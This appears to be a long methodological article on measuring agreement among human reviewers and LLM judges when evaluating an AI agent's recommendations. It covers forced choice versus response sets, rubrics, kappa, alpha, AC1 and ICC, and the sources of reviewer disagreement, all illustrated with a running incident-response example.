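### What forced choice costs when choosing a judge

The published study tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with people's forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

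In the earlier version, which used eight models, the tasks included deciding whether comments were toxic, whether summaries were fluent and whether one sentence followed from another. Each judge answered every item ten times in each format. Guerdan and colleagues then compared how well the chosen judges decided which outputs to block and estimated how many outputs had a certain property.

The judges differed greatly in how they handled items with more than one reasonable answer. On the fluency task, when a judge picked "not fluent", the estimated chance that it also found "fluent" reasonable ranged from 10% to 53% across models. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure for this task, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. But on one of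 the sentence tasks, the same judge ranked first on both a forced-choice measure and the practical test.

The 31% figure is a worst case based on simulated human views. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of those who picked the negative option would also have found the positive one reasonable. They varied that share across the range they had estimated for the judges. They also assumed that nobody who picked the positive option found the negative one reasonable, which seems unlikely for real reviewers.

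A further assumption is that everyone with the same response set has the same chance of picking each option on a given item. The shop's panel would probably violate this assumption, because among reviewers who find both answers reasonable, an engineer may favour the rollback and a customer-operations lead may favour waiting. The proof shows that forced choice loses information, but how much that loss would matter to the shop depends on its reviewers and judges.

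The shop could estimate how people turn response sets into single choices by asking for both kinds of rating on a sample of items. In the simulations, about 100 paired ratings were enough for this estimate, and the judges selected this way were almost as good as those selected with complete response sets. An evaluator who already has thousands of accept-or-reject ratings can therefore still use them.

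### Whether rubrics remove disagreement or move it

A rubric replaces one broad question with many narrow ones, and people can agree almost perfectly on the answers. The MKA benchmark has 200 tasks with an average of 71 criteria each. In a study of 50 tasks, three experts independently decided whether an agent's work met each criterion. Pairs of experts agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance. Singh and colleagues say they expected this because the criteria are objective checks, such as whether a value is calculated correctly or a required field is present. The study covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, so the figure may not hold for minor ones.

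Experts agreed much less about cancer care. Zhang and colleagues wrote 17,688 criteria for individual patients, and three clinical experts applied the relevant ones to 108 responses from language models. Pairs of experts agreed on 84.0% of criteria overall. Agreement was 77.6% on the quality of decisions, 77.9% on the use of evidence, and 69.3% on whether a response had correctly judged the patient's current state and whether there was enough evidence for a decision.

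Part of the gap comes from the scale. On those three kinds of criteria, the experts could mark a response as meeting the criterion, partly meeting it, getting it wrong or leaving it out. Two experts might agree that a response fell short but disagree about whether it was wrong or incomplete. Still, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the experts agreed least on the criteria that needed the most clinical judgement. Splitting a question into smaller ones helps less when the smaller ones are also hard. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, raters shared a rubric but still had to score how funny they personally found an invented acronym, which reasonable people often disagree about.

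High agreement on whether work meets a criterion doesn't show that the criterion belonged in the rubric. For each MKA task, one professional solved the problem and wrote the criteria, and a second with the same kind of job reviewed the task. The three experts who graded the work agreed on whether it met those criteria, but nobody measured whether other professionals would have written the same ones.

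Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, came closer to testing this. They collected 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, and asked physicians to write their own answers to 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians graded these answers, which met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%.

Some of those physicians may have left out points they considered obvious, and most physicians in the pool that wrote and graded answers were still in training. The benchmark also excludes cases on which language models had scored above 50%, so it contains few easy ones. But a physician who answers a patient's question well could still miss most of the points on another physician's checklist. All 11 language models in the main test met a larger share of the criteria than the physicians did, between 40% and 52%, although a language model graded their answers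 and they answered all 2,500 cases. An answer may score higher on a long checklist by covering many points than by choosing the right ones.

In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues found that too few criteria missed important content and too many drew attention to minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so they settled on 30 for every case. Each criterion counts equally, so forgetting an emergency warning lowers the score by the same amount as forgetting a minor courtesy.

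Yes-or-no criteria also didn't settle every dispute about grading. Two groups of physicians each judged whether answers met the criteria in the same 82,500 cases. On a measure where 1 means identical decisions, their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model had written the answers. The difficult cases often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

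The cancer study also shows that a rubric can require things that were not in the request. Zhang and colleagues kept the patients and criteria the same but replaced focused requests with broad ones. Average scores for decision quality fell for all 30 models, by a median of about 10 points. Zhang and colleagues caution that a lower score means the response covered less of what the rubric required, and that it may still have correctly answered the broader question.

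In the incident example, a narrow criterion would remove some of the disagreement. If the form for item 10 asked which data centre would receive the traffic, B would probably notice the misreading. For item 7, narrow criteria would only seem to remove the disagreement. If the rubric had one criterion for restoring the checkout quickly and another for keeping every unsaved order, all four reviewers would agree that the rollback meets the first and fails the second.

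The problem returns when someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. MKA gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 5 and scores the work by the share of the total weight it earns. The rollback scores 71% if A writes the shop's rubric and gives speed a weight of 5 and saved orders a weight of 2, but only 29% if C writes it and reverses the weights.

Moving the disagreement into the rubric can still be useful, because the panel can argue about the weights once, before an outage, with the director present. The shop could have A and C write separate rubrics and score the agent with both to see how much the score depends on who wrote the rubric. If only one of them writes a rubric, the reviewers may agree on every criterion while the score reflects one department's priorities.

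## Measuring how far reviewers agree

The shop's panel has given 40 ratings, four for each of the agent's ten recommendations. The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement. For two reviewers, this is the share of items they rated the same way. For a larger panel, the usual method is to compare every pair of reviewers on every item and average the results.

Four reviewers make six pairs. All six pairs agree on items 1 to 6. On items 7 to 9, only two pairs agree (A with B, and C with D). On item 10, the three pairs that don't include B agree. The panel's agreement is therefore (6 × 1 + 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/2) / 10, or 0.75.

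Some agreement would arise even if nobody read the recommendations. Two people who toss a coin for each item will agree about half the time. Agreement coefficients therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, and most of them have the same form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

As with the kappas in the hate-speech experiment, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance agreement.

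### Coefficients for accept-or-reject ratings

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures agreement between two reviewers. It calculates chance agreement from how often each reviewer gives each rating. Reviewer A accepted seven of the ten recommendations and reviewer B accepted six. If their ratings were unrelated, both would accept 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the recommendations and both would reject 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so they would agree on 0.54. They agreed on nine of the ten, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.78.

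Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels by pooling everyone's ratings. The shop's panel accepted in 25 of its 40 ratings (0.625), so two ratings drawn at random from the pool would match with probability 0.625² + 0.375² = 0.531. With observed agreement of 0.75, Fleiss's kappa is 0.467. The standard formula requires the same number of ratings for every item, but different people can rate different items.

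Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, counts disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

The panel's observed disagreement is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Alpha's chance disagreement is the probability of drawing one acceptance and one rejection from the 40 ratings without putting the first back, which is 2 × 25 × 15 / (40 × 39) = 0.481. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25 / 0.481 = 0.48. It differs slightly from Fleiss's kappa because the first rating isn't put back, and the difference shrinks as the number of ratings grows. In the handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, the statistician Kilem Gwet questions whether this adjustment for small samples has any benefit.

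Alpha has the practical advantage of handling missing ratings, since it includes any item that at least two people rated. If D had skipped item 9, alpha would use the other three ratings and rise to 0.51, even though the panel would be no more united than before. Reviewers who skip hard items can therefore make a panel look more consistent than it is.

Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, defines chance agreement differently. With two options, chance agreement is twice the share of acceptances multiplied by the share of rejections. For the shop's panel, that is 2 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.469, so AC1 is 0.53. The choice of coefficient makes little difference here but can make a large one when reviewers accept almost everything.

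### Ordered scales and numerical scores

Suppose the shop adds a middle option, so that reviewers can reject a recommendation (0), accept it with changes (1) or accept it (2). Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 as no better than one between 0 and 2. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives larger disagreements more weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / chance weighted disagreement)

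Linear weights count a one-step disagreement as 1 and a two-step disagreement as 2, while quadratic weights count them as 1 and 4. Suppose two reviewers rate the same ten recommendations, each gives three 0s, three 1s and four 2s, and they disagree on two items.

| The two disagreements | Kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both between 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Both between 0 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

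The evaluator chooses the weights, and should do so before seeing the ratings to avoid picking whichever weights give the best-looking result. Linear weights assume that the difference between "reject" and "accept with changes" matters as much as the difference between "accept with changes" and "accept".

Alpha also has a version for ordered scales, which works for any number of reviewers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used it in evaluating a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored the chatbot's answers to 43 questions for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2. Fleiss's kappa was 0.52, but ordinal alpha was 0.69, because many disagreements were between scores of 1 and 2.

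For numerical scores, such as 0 to 100, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It measures how much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

Variance measures spread using squared distances from the average. If reviewers give similar scores to the same item but different scores to different items, the ICC is close to 1. As an illustration, the shop can apply the formula to its 0s and 1s. The average variance within an item and the estimated variance between items are both 0.125, so the ICC is 0.50.

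That figure is for a single rating. An evaluator who plans to use the panel's average should use the average-rating ICC, which divides the variance within items by the number of reviewers. With four reviewers, this ICC is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.125 / 4), or 0.80. Papers sometimes report "the ICC" without specifying which one, and the two can differ widely.

A one-way ICC, like the one above, suits tests where different reviewers rate different items. If the same reviewers rate everything, a two-way ICC can measure either absolute agreement or consistency. Suppose A gives four recommendations 2, 3, 4 and 5, and C gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their consistency is 1.00 because they put the recommendations in the same order with the same gaps, but their absolute agreement is only 0.77. Consistency is enough for ranking recommendations, but absolute agreement matters if the shop blocks everything that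 scores below 3.

| Measure | Reviewers | Missing ratings | Suitable ratings | Incident example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two or more | Yes | Categories | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Unordered categories | 0.17 to 1.00, depending on the pair |
| Weighted kappa | Two | No | Ordered categories | Same as Cohen's kappa with two options |
| Fleiss's kappa | Two or more, same number per item | No | Unordered categories | 0.47 |
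| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Categories, ordered scales or numbers | 0.48 |
| AC1 | Two or more | Yes | Unordered categories | 0.53 |
| ICC | Two or more | In some versions | Numbers | 0.50 for one rating, 0.80 for the average of four |

### Looking at the pairs

A kappa of 0.47 looks like the result of poor rating. If all four reviewers had been equally careless, the six pairs would probably have similar kappas. They don't:

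| Pair | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both engineers) | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| C and D (both customer operations) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A with C or D | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| B with C or D | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Reviewers agree much more closely within departments than across them. The overall coefficient combines the panel's two coherent camps. Correcting B's misreading of item 10 would raise the kappa for A and B to 1.00, but Fleiss's kappa for the whole panel would only rise to 0.56. The coefficient could therefore look mediocre even if the shop removed every mistake from its ratings.

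How well two reviewers agree doesn't always depend on whether they belong to the same group. In *Interrater reliability in the assessment of physiotherapy students*, six examiners in two groups of three gave students an overall rating. The ICC was 0.755 for one pair and 0.011 for another, but examiners agreed no more within their own group than with the other group.

A large panel also has many pairs of reviewers, and some will agree closely by luck. If the shop finds two camps by searching through the pairs, it should check whether the same division appears on new items. In the incident example, the reviewers' job titles at least gave a reason to expect the division before anyone calculated a kappa.

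### The prevalence problem

An agent that usually gives good advice produces a lopsided set of ratings, and this can have a strange effect on kappa. Suppose two reviewers rate 100 recommendations:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 90 | 5 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 5 | 0 |

Two reviewers agree on 90 of 100 items, and each accepts 95. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly above their actual agreement of 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or −0.05. AC1's chance agreement is only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89. Judged by kappa, the reviewers seem to agree no better than chance, but judged by AC1, they seem to agree very well. If they had jointly accepted 45 items and jointly rejected 45, with the same ten disagreements, both coefficients would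 be 0.80.

*Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* (2026) tested a form for recording the features of people's recovery stories. For a question about visual difficulty, repeated ratings matched 98.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.00. If everyone gives every item the same answer, kappa is undefined, because chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

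The problem also makes it hard to compare test sets. If two reviewers each misjudge 10% of good recommendations and 10% of bad ones, independently of each other, they will agree 82% of the time. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the recommendations are good, but only 0.25 if 95% are good, although the reviewers are equally accurate in both cases. AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76. A shop that improves its agent and sees kappa fall might wrongly conclude that its reviewers have become careless.

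### Which coefficient to trust

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 in all cases. They asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. All three agreed on 48 of the trials when asked whether each had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. Kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. Zec and colleagues consider the low kappa misleading because it conflicts so sharply with how often the evaluators agreed.

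Gwet makes the more theoretical objection that Cohen's formula gives the chance of agreement only if the two reviewers rate independently, which reviewers who read the same material and mostly agree do not do. In the example with 100 recommendations, the chance figure of 0.905 is how often two reviewers would agree if each accepted 95% of recommendations at random, and few reviewers work that way.

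However, two people who approve nearly everything without reading it would produce much the same table, and an evaluator needs to be able to detect them. The reviewers in that example never rejected the same recommendation, so their ratings give no evidence that they can agree on which recommendations are bad. The kappa of −0.05 reflects this better than the AC1 of 0.89.

The trial study has the same weakness. One of the three evaluators never chose "community", so the panel never unanimously put a trial in that category. On a separate question about trial design, kappa was 0.230 and AC1 was 0.781. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the most common one. The low kappa was therefore a useful warning that someone who saw only AC1 would have missed.

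Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested the coefficients on a task with known answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers set the lengths so that people would mainly guess between the two longest bars. Two people who guess between two bars are as likely to agree on the wrong one as on the right one, so the researchers estimated lucky agreement as twice the number of shared wrong answers. They subtracted this from total agreement to get what they called true reliability.

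Zhao and colleagues then built 384 rating sessions from the results. Percent agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 explained 72%, and Cohen's kappa and alpha each explained 31%. Percent agreement overestimated reliability by 13 percentage points on average, and kappa underestimated it by about 32. When the researchers concentrated the right answers more heavily in one category, true reliability stayed at about 0.55, but average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

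This is good evidence that a low kappa doesn't prove guesswork, but it doesn't make percent agreement the best measure for every purpose. Percent agreement had a built-in advantage because the researchers calculated true reliability by subtracting lucky agreement from it. The bar task also had a correct answer, the longest bar, but items 7 to 9 have none, so the shop can't count shared mistakes on them.

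AC1 has its own flaw, because its chance agreement falls when the form has more options, even if nobody uses them. If the shop added two options that no reviewer picked, its AC1 would rise from 0.53 to 0.70. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that going from two options to eight barely changed true reliability, but average AC1 rose from 0.47 to 0.66. Gwet's chapter says that AC1 overcomes kappa's limitations "to a large extent". It cites a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013).

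The choice of coefficient matters less when reviewers use the options about equally often. In an example in Gwet's chapter, two raters agree on 75 of 100 subjects, and kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50. If kappa and AC1 are far apart, an evaluator should publish the full table of counts and look at acceptances and rejections separately. In the lopsided example, the reviewers agreed on 90 of the 95 items that the first reviewer accepted, and on none of the five that the first reviewer rejected. Those two figures are more informative than either coefficient. For forms with several categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) similarly advises checking a coefficient for each category.

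### One set of ratings, two scales

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) shows how much the scale and the coefficient can affect the reported agreement. The study compared three general language models with two products made for doctors and Google's AI search summaries, using 100 questions that clinicians had asked during routine care. Twelve clinicians rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity on a scale from 1 to 4. Three of them, assigned at random, rated each answer without knowing which system had written it.

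In their replies to the journal's reviewers, Vishwanath and colleagues report an ordinal alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, with 89% to 95% of ratings within one point of each other. These figures are compatible because the scores were bunched together. The six systems' average scores ranged only from 3.17 to 3.62. If clinicians gave only 3s and 4s, all their ratings would be within one point of each other even if they chose at random.

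The researchers then grouped the scores into acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable (1 or 2), and reported much higher agreement of 0.55 to 0.83. But they used a different coefficient, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For two options, PABAK sets chance agreement at one half, regardless of how often reviewers choose each option, so it equals twice the proportion of agreement minus 1. The reported range corresponds to agreement of about 78% to 92%.

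Since both the scale and the coefficient changed, the two results don't show how much the simpler scale helped. If clinicians rated 90% of answers acceptable and pairs of them agreed 85% of the time, PABAK would be 0.70, but alpha would be about 0.17, no better than on the four-point scale. The true figures may differ. A fair comparison would use the same coefficient for both scales.

The high PABAK of 0.86 for flagging harmful answers needs similar care. If clinicians rarely flagged anything, most of that agreement would be about harmless answers, and it would be little evidence that they recognise the same dangers. Similarly, agreement among the shop's reviewers on routine restarts would not be evidence that they would agree about a dangerous one.

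A simpler scale can still be the right choice if the shop only needs to know whether to block a recommendation, because the difference between a 3 and a 4 may not matter. But if the shop wants to know which of two acceptable plans is better, merging the scores discards the information it needs.

The clinicians agreed poorly on individual answers but much better on how to rank the systems. All 12 ranked the general models above the clinical products. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.651. Each clinician gave about 150 sets of scores, roughly 25 per system, which would have averaged out much of the random variation in single ratings.

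### What averaging can and cannot do

The effect of averaging follows from the ICC. Suppose each rating is the sum of a stable value for the item and an error, and the reviewers' errors are independent. Averaging k ratings leaves the stable part alone but divides the variance of the errors by k. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

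This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. With r = 0.50 and four reviewers, it gives 2 / 2.5 = 0.80, the same as the average-rating ICC for the shop's panel. With 16 reviewers, it gives 0.94. If a single rating has a reliability of only 0.15, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.35, and the average of 23 has a reliability of 0.80.

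So the shop could report a reliability of 0.80 from the same ratings that gave a kappa of 0.47. That would be accurate as a claim that another four reviewers from the same population would probably produce similar averages, but it wouldn't show that the averages are meaningful. On item 7, both engineers accepted the rollback and both customer-operations leads rejected it, so the average of 0.5 matches nobody's rating. Hiring 12 more reviewers with the same mix of priorities would only make that average more stable.

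The formula counts anything all reviewers share, including a mistake, as part of the item's stable value. Averaging is therefore most useful when the stable value is what the evaluator wants and the rest is error. If several engineers estimate how many orders a rollback will lose, their average is likely to be more accurate than a typical single estimate, as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

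### Confidence intervals

An agreement coefficient from ten items is very uncertain. The jackknife can estimate this uncertainty by recalculating the coefficient with each item left out in turn. For the shop's Fleiss's kappa of 0.47, it gives a standard error of about 0.24 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94. The ratings are therefore compatible with anything from almost no agreement beyond chance to nearly perfect agreement. To narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side, the shop would need more than 200 items with a similar mix of ratings.

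Published intervals can be just as wide. The kappa of 0.042 in the trial study had an interval from −1 to 1, the whole range of the scale. The physiotherapy examiners' lowest ICC, 0.011, had an interval from −0.347 to 0.369.

Software can also produce wrong intervals. In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, Gwet argues that researchers systematically misuse the standard variance formula for Fleiss's kappa and that the formula can't support confidence intervals. SPSS and other statistical packages have used it. A safer method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples of items from the original set, with replacement, and recalculates the coefficient for each sample. Each item's four ratings should stay together, because the shop's 40 ratings come from only ten independent items.

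An interval based on resampled items covers the uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of reviewers, which may matter more. If the shop wants to know how its other engineers would rate the same recommendations, it has to collect ratings from some of them.

### Conventional thresholds

The best-known labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values from 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the divisions were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide. In Krippendorff's field, the analysis of texts and media, researchers commonly use stricter limits for alpha, requiring at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667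 for tentative ones.

People don't even apply the labels consistently. Vishwanath and colleagues describe their alpha of 0.10 to 0.20 as "fair", but it would be "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale, and the emergency physician John Lee calls it "poor" in *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth* (2026). Farinas and colleagues could call agreement on the same correctness ratings "substantial" or "moderate", depending on whether they used ordinal alpha or Fleiss's kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

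The labels also don't account for the share of recommendations that are good. The two imaginary reviewers who each made mistakes on 10% of items would have "substantial" agreement if half the recommendations were good, but only "fair" agreement if 95% were.

A fixed minimum alpha can be harmful when reviewers disagree for good reasons. If the shop required an alpha of 0.667, its panel would fail. The easiest way to pass would be to dismiss C and D, since the two engineers alone have an alpha of 0.79. The agent's evaluation would then look more trustworthy, but nobody would be left on the panel to object to losing customers' orders.

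A more useful threshold is based on the errors an evaluator can tolerate. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) had three experts take 300 time measurements from videos and averaged their results into a reference set. They then simulated 4,900 evaluators by adding different amounts of random and systematic error to the reference set. This showed what level of agreement corresponded to a given amount of error in that task.

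The shop could do something similar with recommendations that clearly succeed or fail, such as items 1 to 6. It could simulate reviewers who misread 2%, 5% or 10% of them, decide how many wrong ratings it can accept, and set the minimum agreement for those items accordingly. Items 7 to 9 have no correct rating, so the shop can't simulate errors on them and shouldn't set a minimum for them.

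## Finding out why reviewers disagree

No agreement coefficient can tell reviewer B's misreading of item 10 from a difference in priorities, so the shop has to go back to its reviewers. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Ask reviewers to rate some items again without seeing their earlier ratings.
2. Compare how strict the reviewers are on average.
3. Look for camps, meaning groups of reviewers who agree with each other and differ from the rest.
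4. Supply any facts that were missing and ask for new ratings.
5. Interview the reviewers about the items that still divide them.

Steps 2 and 3 need no new ratings, but their results are easier to interpret after step 1. Two reviewers who would change their minds next month don't share a settled view. Interviews come last because people can often find a good reason for a rating they have already given, even one they gave by mistake.

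### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The first three steps correspond to three kinds of variation that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe in their 2021 book *Noise*. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply them to oncologists who outline tumours for radiotherapy. If one oncologist consistently draws larger outlines than another, the difference is level noise. If an oncologist draws larger outlines only for certain kinds of tumour, that is pattern noise. Occasion noise comes from passing conditions such as tiredness or time pressure. The book relates these ideas in two equations:

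mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the average error, and system noise is the total variation between people who judge the same cases. Part of system noise is pattern noise, which comes from reviewers reacting differently to particular cases. The book counts occasion noise, such as a momentary lapse, as part of pattern noise. An evaluator should separate occasion noise from stable reactions, because a reviewer would repeat a stable reaction next month but probably not a lapse.

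The book defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should ideally be identical. That definition suits judgements about tumours, which have real edges, but nobody has shown that the shop's engineers and customer-operations leads ought to agree about item 7. The first equation also measures errors from a true value, which item 7 doesn't have. The shop can still use the second equation, which only compares reviewers with each other, as long as the shop doesn't assume that all "pattern noise" is bad.

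### Estimating each kind

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a model with a separate term for each source of variation. In simplified form, the rating that reviewer i gives item j on occasion t is:

Y(i, j) at t = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + δ(i, j) + σ(i, j, t)

Here μ is the reviewers' shared view of the item, and β is whatever makes the item hard for everyone. The reviewer's general tendency is ρ, which produces level noise. The reviewer's own stable reading of that item is δ, which produces pattern noise, and σ is the effect of the moment. For accept-or-reject ratings, the sum represents a tendency to accept, which a further formula turns into a probability. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

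total variance = item variance + level variance + pattern variance + occasion variance

Ratings alone can't separate μ from β, because both move everyone's rating of an item in the same direction. If each reviewer rates each item only once, they can't separate δ from σ either. B's 0 on item 10, for example, could be a lasting objection or a lapse. If reviewers rate different items, a strict reviewer may be hard to distinguish from one who happened to get bad recommendations.

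The shop's 40 ratings are enough for a rough estimate of level noise. For each item, the shop adds up the squared distances between the four ratings and their average. Items 7, 8 and 9 contribute 1 each, item 10 contributes 0.75 and the rest contribute nothing, for a total of 3.75. The reviewers' average ratings are 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the panel's average is 0.625. The squared distances between the reviewers' averages and the panel's add up to 0.0075. Multiplied by the ten items, that is 0.075, or 2% of the 3.75. Although the panel is deeply divided on three items, hardly any of the variation comes from some reviewers being stricter than others. The other 98% is pattern and occasion noise combined.

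Having reviewers rate the same recommendations a second time would separate occasion noise from the other two kinds. All three kinds make reviewers disagree with each other, but only occasion noise makes a reviewer change their rating between rounds. If reviewers changed 5% of their ratings and pairs of reviewers disagreed on 25% of recommendations, occasion noise would account for about a fifth of the disagreement between reviewers.

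The calculation must also remove real differences between items. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 aren't. A formula that measures pattern noise by the spread of the items' averages gives 0.49, even though there is no disagreement.

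Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein expect pattern noise to matter more than level noise. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they call noise "mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions". *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found stable pattern noise more often than occasion noise. This may be partly because researchers rarely ask people to judge the same case twice.

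### Rating the same items again

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) tested how consistently evaluators apply the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating how dangerous a software flaw is. Nine months after a first survey, 59 of them re-rated two flaws each, along with two new ones as distractors. Depending on the flaw, between 34% and 56% chose a different severity category the second time. Across the four repeated flaws, 24 ratings went down and 27 went up, so the evaluators hadn't simply become stricter. The researchers had chosen two of the flaws because these divided evaluators more than similar flaws did, so ordinary flaws might produce fewer changes.

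The shop could use the same design, with several weeks between rounds and new recommendations mixed in with the old ones. It should also repeat a few recommendations that everyone agreed on. If those ratings change too, careless reading or a confusing form is a more likely cause than the difficulty of the decision.

A changed rating isn't always a mistake. A reviewer may accept a rollback in March and reject it in April because both answers seem reasonable, so the second form should ask for every answer the reviewer considers reasonable. One part of a judgement can also change while another stays the same. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled them, then repeated the task months later. The boundaries were much the same, but the labels differed. A reviewer might likewise notice the same risk both times but reach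 a different verdict.

Asking people to check their own reasons can help distinguish mistakes from settled views. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first made the second true, false or neither, and explain each label in one sentence. At least a month later, the annotators read all 1,933 explanations without names and judged whether each made sense. They approved 88.6% of their own. Removing the explanations rejected by the annotators who wrote them raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. The items still had an average of 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8, so mistakes explained only part of the disagreement.

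In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a vote among those three would have kept the mistake.

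One weakness of the method is that the annotators saw everyone's explanations while checking their own. A colleague's argument may have persuaded some of them even though they had made no mistake. The shop should collect its blind second ratings before it shows reviewers each other's reasons.

### Strictness and camps

If one reviewer gives lower scores than another across all kinds of items, the two reviewers probably have different standards for what counts as acceptable. The shop should compare their averages for each criterion as well as overall, since a reviewer who is strict about lost orders and lenient about slow service may still have a typical overall average.

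To find camps, the shop can adjust for each reviewer's strictness and then check which pairs still agree more than others. Chew and colleagues ran a similar test on the sentence data, checking whether particular pairs of annotators were especially likely to approve each other's explanations. The variance was 1.16 for the approving annotator, 0.94 for the item and 0.23 for the particular pair. They conclude that the annotators were applying individual standards more than pursuing one shared truth.

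That conclusion is stronger than the figures justify. The largest component measures how readily each person approved explanations, which is a form of strictness. One unusual person among the four could produce much of it. The pair component, which is the best sign of camps, was much smaller than the item component. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

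Even when reviewers form real camps, some may not have read the rule they disagree about. In the security study, one flaw let a malicious script run when someone opened a certain web page. When asked whether an attack needed any action by the victim, 58% of evaluators said yes. One of them wrote of being "in the UI:R camp", using the rating system's code for that answer. That answer is correct, because the system's official examples count opening the page as an action. But over 30% of the evaluators had never consulted the system's documentation, and those who used it while rating did better. Showing both camps the rule would reveal whether they disagree with it or didn't know about it.

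### Missing facts and interviews

Some ratings would change in any second round, so reviewers may agree more after the shop supplies a missing fact even if the fact made no difference. A fair test is to add the missing facts to half of the disputed items, leave the rest unchanged, and have reviewers rate them all again. If ratings converge mainly on the items with new facts, missing information probably caused some of the disagreement. New facts can also divide reviewers who had agreed only because they made different assumptions.

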